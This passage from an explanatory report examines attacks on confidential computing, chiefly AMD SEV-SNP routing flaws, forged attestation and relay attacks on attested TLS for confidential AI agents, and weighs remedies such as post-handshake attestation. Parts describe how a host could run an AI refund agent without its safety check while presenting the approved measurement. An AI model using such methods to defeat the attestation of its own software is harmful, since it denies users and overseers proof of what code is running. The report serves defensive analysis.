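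*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, presents an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs, that needs no physical access. The attacker is a malicious host that controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attacker.

The flaw is in how an AMD processor routes data between its parts. Untrusted firmware helps configure the routing, and bad settings can leave the table that protects VMs' memory wrongly initialized. AMD's security processor then reports no problem. The host can then read and change a victim VM's memory, or give an altered VM the measurement of the original. In the researchers' tests, the forged measurement worked every time. They could also switch a VM into debugging mode after it had passed attestation. The switch took 1.6 milliseconds on average, and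 the VM couldn't detect it.

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published in April, rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists patches, released between late November and mid-December 2025, for four series of EPYC server processors. It also lists the minimum firmware version a patched machine should report. A customer's software has to check this version as well as the program's hash, because a malicious host has no reason to install the patch.

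SEV-SNP remained vulnerable after the patch. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes a different attack through the same interconnect. XCA's *Mior* (2026), released in September, again corrupts the routing and can forge valid attestation reports using only software. *SKYFALL* describes a different flaw, which lets privileged software on an AMD machine recover data from a confidential VM through traces left in the processor's cache. This flaw could expose the payment key even if every attestation report were accurate.

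Schlüter and colleagues could not run equivalent experiments on Intel processors because Intel doesn't document the relevant checks, so these results don't show that Intel is safer against a malicious host. They also had no hardware with Arm CCA, the technology behind Airlock, but Arm's published design calls for signed software throughout start-up.

Fabricked and Mior mainly help the host operator. An employee of the company that rents out the shop's server could use them to copy the payment key from a confidential VM, or to run a version of the agent without the check and still show customers the approved measurement. The check was put in a confidential VM mainly to protect against such an employee.

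### A genuine report from the wrong machine

An accurate report can still mislead the customer if their messages go to a different machine. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally uses a certificate to show whose server is at the other end. Some forms of attested TLS send the attestation instead. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that this replaces the goals of TLS with those of attestation, so the customer learns what software the server runs but not whether the server belongs to the shop.

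This allows a diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects the connection to another machine. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) explains that an attacker on the network needs the attestation key of only one machine, anywhere in the world. An attacker with a key stolen using TEE.fail could therefore harm an honest shop's customers without touching the shop's server.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied relay attacks, which remain possible even if designers prevent diversion. In a relay attack, the client accepts genuine evidence from one machine while exchanging data with another. The researchers used AI agents as their motivating example. Their condition for a secure connection is roughly:

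If the client accepts evidence that the server issued, the client's connection has the same key as the connection on which the server issued that evidence.

The attestation has to be tied to the same encrypted connection at both ends. If the keys at the two ends can differ, the customer may be encrypting messages for the attacker.

TLS produces several secrets during its handshake, the exchange that sets up a connection, so there are three versions of the condition:

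| Level | Secret that must match | What the secret depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret | A random contribution from each side |
| 2 | Key for the client's handshake messages | The shared secret and each side's complete opening message |
| 3 | Key for the client's data | The shared secret and everything up to the server's final handshake message |

Level 3 implies the other two and is the one that matters to the customer, because the level 3 key encrypts the customer's messages. An attestation sent during the handshake can't achieve level 3. The server sends the attestation before its final handshake message, so the attestation can't contain a value that depends on that message.

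Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of security protocols, to test seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection during the handshake. The methods used nonces, the server's temporary public key, a value computed from the client's opening message, and combinations of the three. All seven allowed relay attacks. A nonce isn't secret, so an attacker can pass it to the genuine agent and return the agent's report. A temporary public key works better, but only if the matching private key stays inside the TEE.

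That last condition limits who could exploit CVE-2026-33697, a flaw in a confidential AI system called Cocos AI. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* states that the attacker must first extract the temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or an attack on the processor. The host operator is in a good position to extract the key and also controls the network around the machine.

The flaw's severity rating is 7.5, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) takes such ratings as evidence that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the ratings are a poor basis for this comparison. TEE.fail yields an attestation key but has no rating, because the manufacturers consider physical attacks out of scope.

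The remedy is to attest after the handshake, before the customer sends anything sensitive. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* argues that the attestation report has to include a TLS exporter, a value that both ends compute from the connection's secrets. An attacker with separate connections to the customer and the genuine agent would have two different exporters, so the agent's report wouldn't match the customer's connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead ties the report to the server's random contribution to one live connection. This contribution is public, so the design relies on the approved software in the VM to protect the secret that matches it.

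Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* that by late November 2026, most of the affected projects had moved to attestation after the handshake or had archived the vulnerable code. They list Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses, as still vulnerable. They also count 20 published vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical, but the count covers related software, such as authorization and key storage, as well as attested TLS.

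If an impostor relayed the refund agent's attestation report to a customer, the report would be accurate, and the real agent would be running the 100-dollar check. But the customer would be giving bank details to the impostor, who could also claim that the shop had refused the refund. The impostor couldn't issue refunds without the payment key, and couldn't get a readable copy of that key by relaying the agent's attestation to AWS's key service.

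### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD don't claim to prevent attacks that use an interposer. Intel repeated after TEE.fail that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because they are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on attacks of Battering RAM's type. AMD does sometimes fix physical attacks anyway, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides patches for one as an additional precaution.

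There are good reasons for the exclusion. Stronger memory encryption would probably limit how much memory a server could protect or how fast it ran, and a well-run data centre controls who can open its servers. Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on whom the attestation is supposed to protect against:

| Who relies on the attestation | Whom they distrust | Is the exclusion acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
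| Shop that rents a server | Intruders in the cloud company's software | Yes, if the company guards its machines well |
| Shop that rents a server | The cloud company itself | No, because its technicians can reach the memory |
| Customer of a shop with its own server | The shop | No, because the shop can install an interposer |
| Customer of a shop that rents a server | The shop | Only if the customer can confirm that the report came from the rented server |

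The exclusion is hardest to defend when the shop distrusts the cloud company. The manufacturers treat the company's hypervisor as hostile but its building as safe, although the same company controls both. This makes sense if the shop fears a remote intruder or an administrator who has no access to the racks, but not if the company's management is dishonest. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that an interposer could also be installed by a rogue technician, through tampering during delivery, or under a legal order.

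Some systems ignore the exclusion. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that accept any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is, so that users don't have to trust its owner. The owner can be the attacker and always has physical access to the computer.

### Remedies

Firmware updates work against some of these attacks. AMD patched Fabricked, but Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. *TEE Anchor* likewise considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

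Revoking a stolen key helps only after somebody learns of the theft, and the TEE.fail researchers took a key from a machine that still appeared fully trusted. With DDRop, there is no stolen key to revoke. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more lasting problem, in which software alone was enough to extract the root seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. AMD derives each attestation key from the chip's secrets and firmware version, so somebody with the seed could presumably sign a report falsely showing the latest patches, which would make checking the reported version useless for that chip.

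Customers can also ask for proof of where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes such an assurance for confidential VMs, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization endorse the machines it holds. These checks would reject a report signed with a key from a server in someone's home.

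This remedy suits a customer who distrusts only the shop, because a large cloud company has little reason to help one shop cheat on refunds. But the customer must now trust the cloud company's staff and whoever maintains the list. Knowing where the machine is doesn't stop the cloud company from attacking its own tenants with Mior or an interposer.

A transparency log addresses a different kind of cheating, in which the shop secretly approves a version for certain customers that leaves out the check. The shop would publish the hash of every approved version in a public record that nobody can rewrite, and customers would reject any version not in the log. But a forged report can contain any hash, including one from the log, so this protection is only as reliable as the hardware reports.

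Using hardware from more than one vendor helps if the vendors have different weaknesses. For example, the shop could split the payment key between an Intel machine and an AMD machine and require both to approve each refund. An attacker with Mior could then defeat the AMD machine but would still need the Intel half of the key. This is much weaker against interposers, because TEE.fail affected both manufacturers and one technician could open both machines. Putting the machines in data centres run by different companies would make that attack harder.

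Finally, the shop can release the payment key only after verification, as it would with AWS's key service. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends this order as a remedy for the connection flaw, although Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product that works this way. But anyone who can forge a report will still receive the key. The shop can reduce the possible loss by asking the payment company to enforce the 100-dollar limit itself and to require a manager's signature from a separate device for larger refunds. An attacker with the key could then issue small refunds, but not the 240-dollar one.
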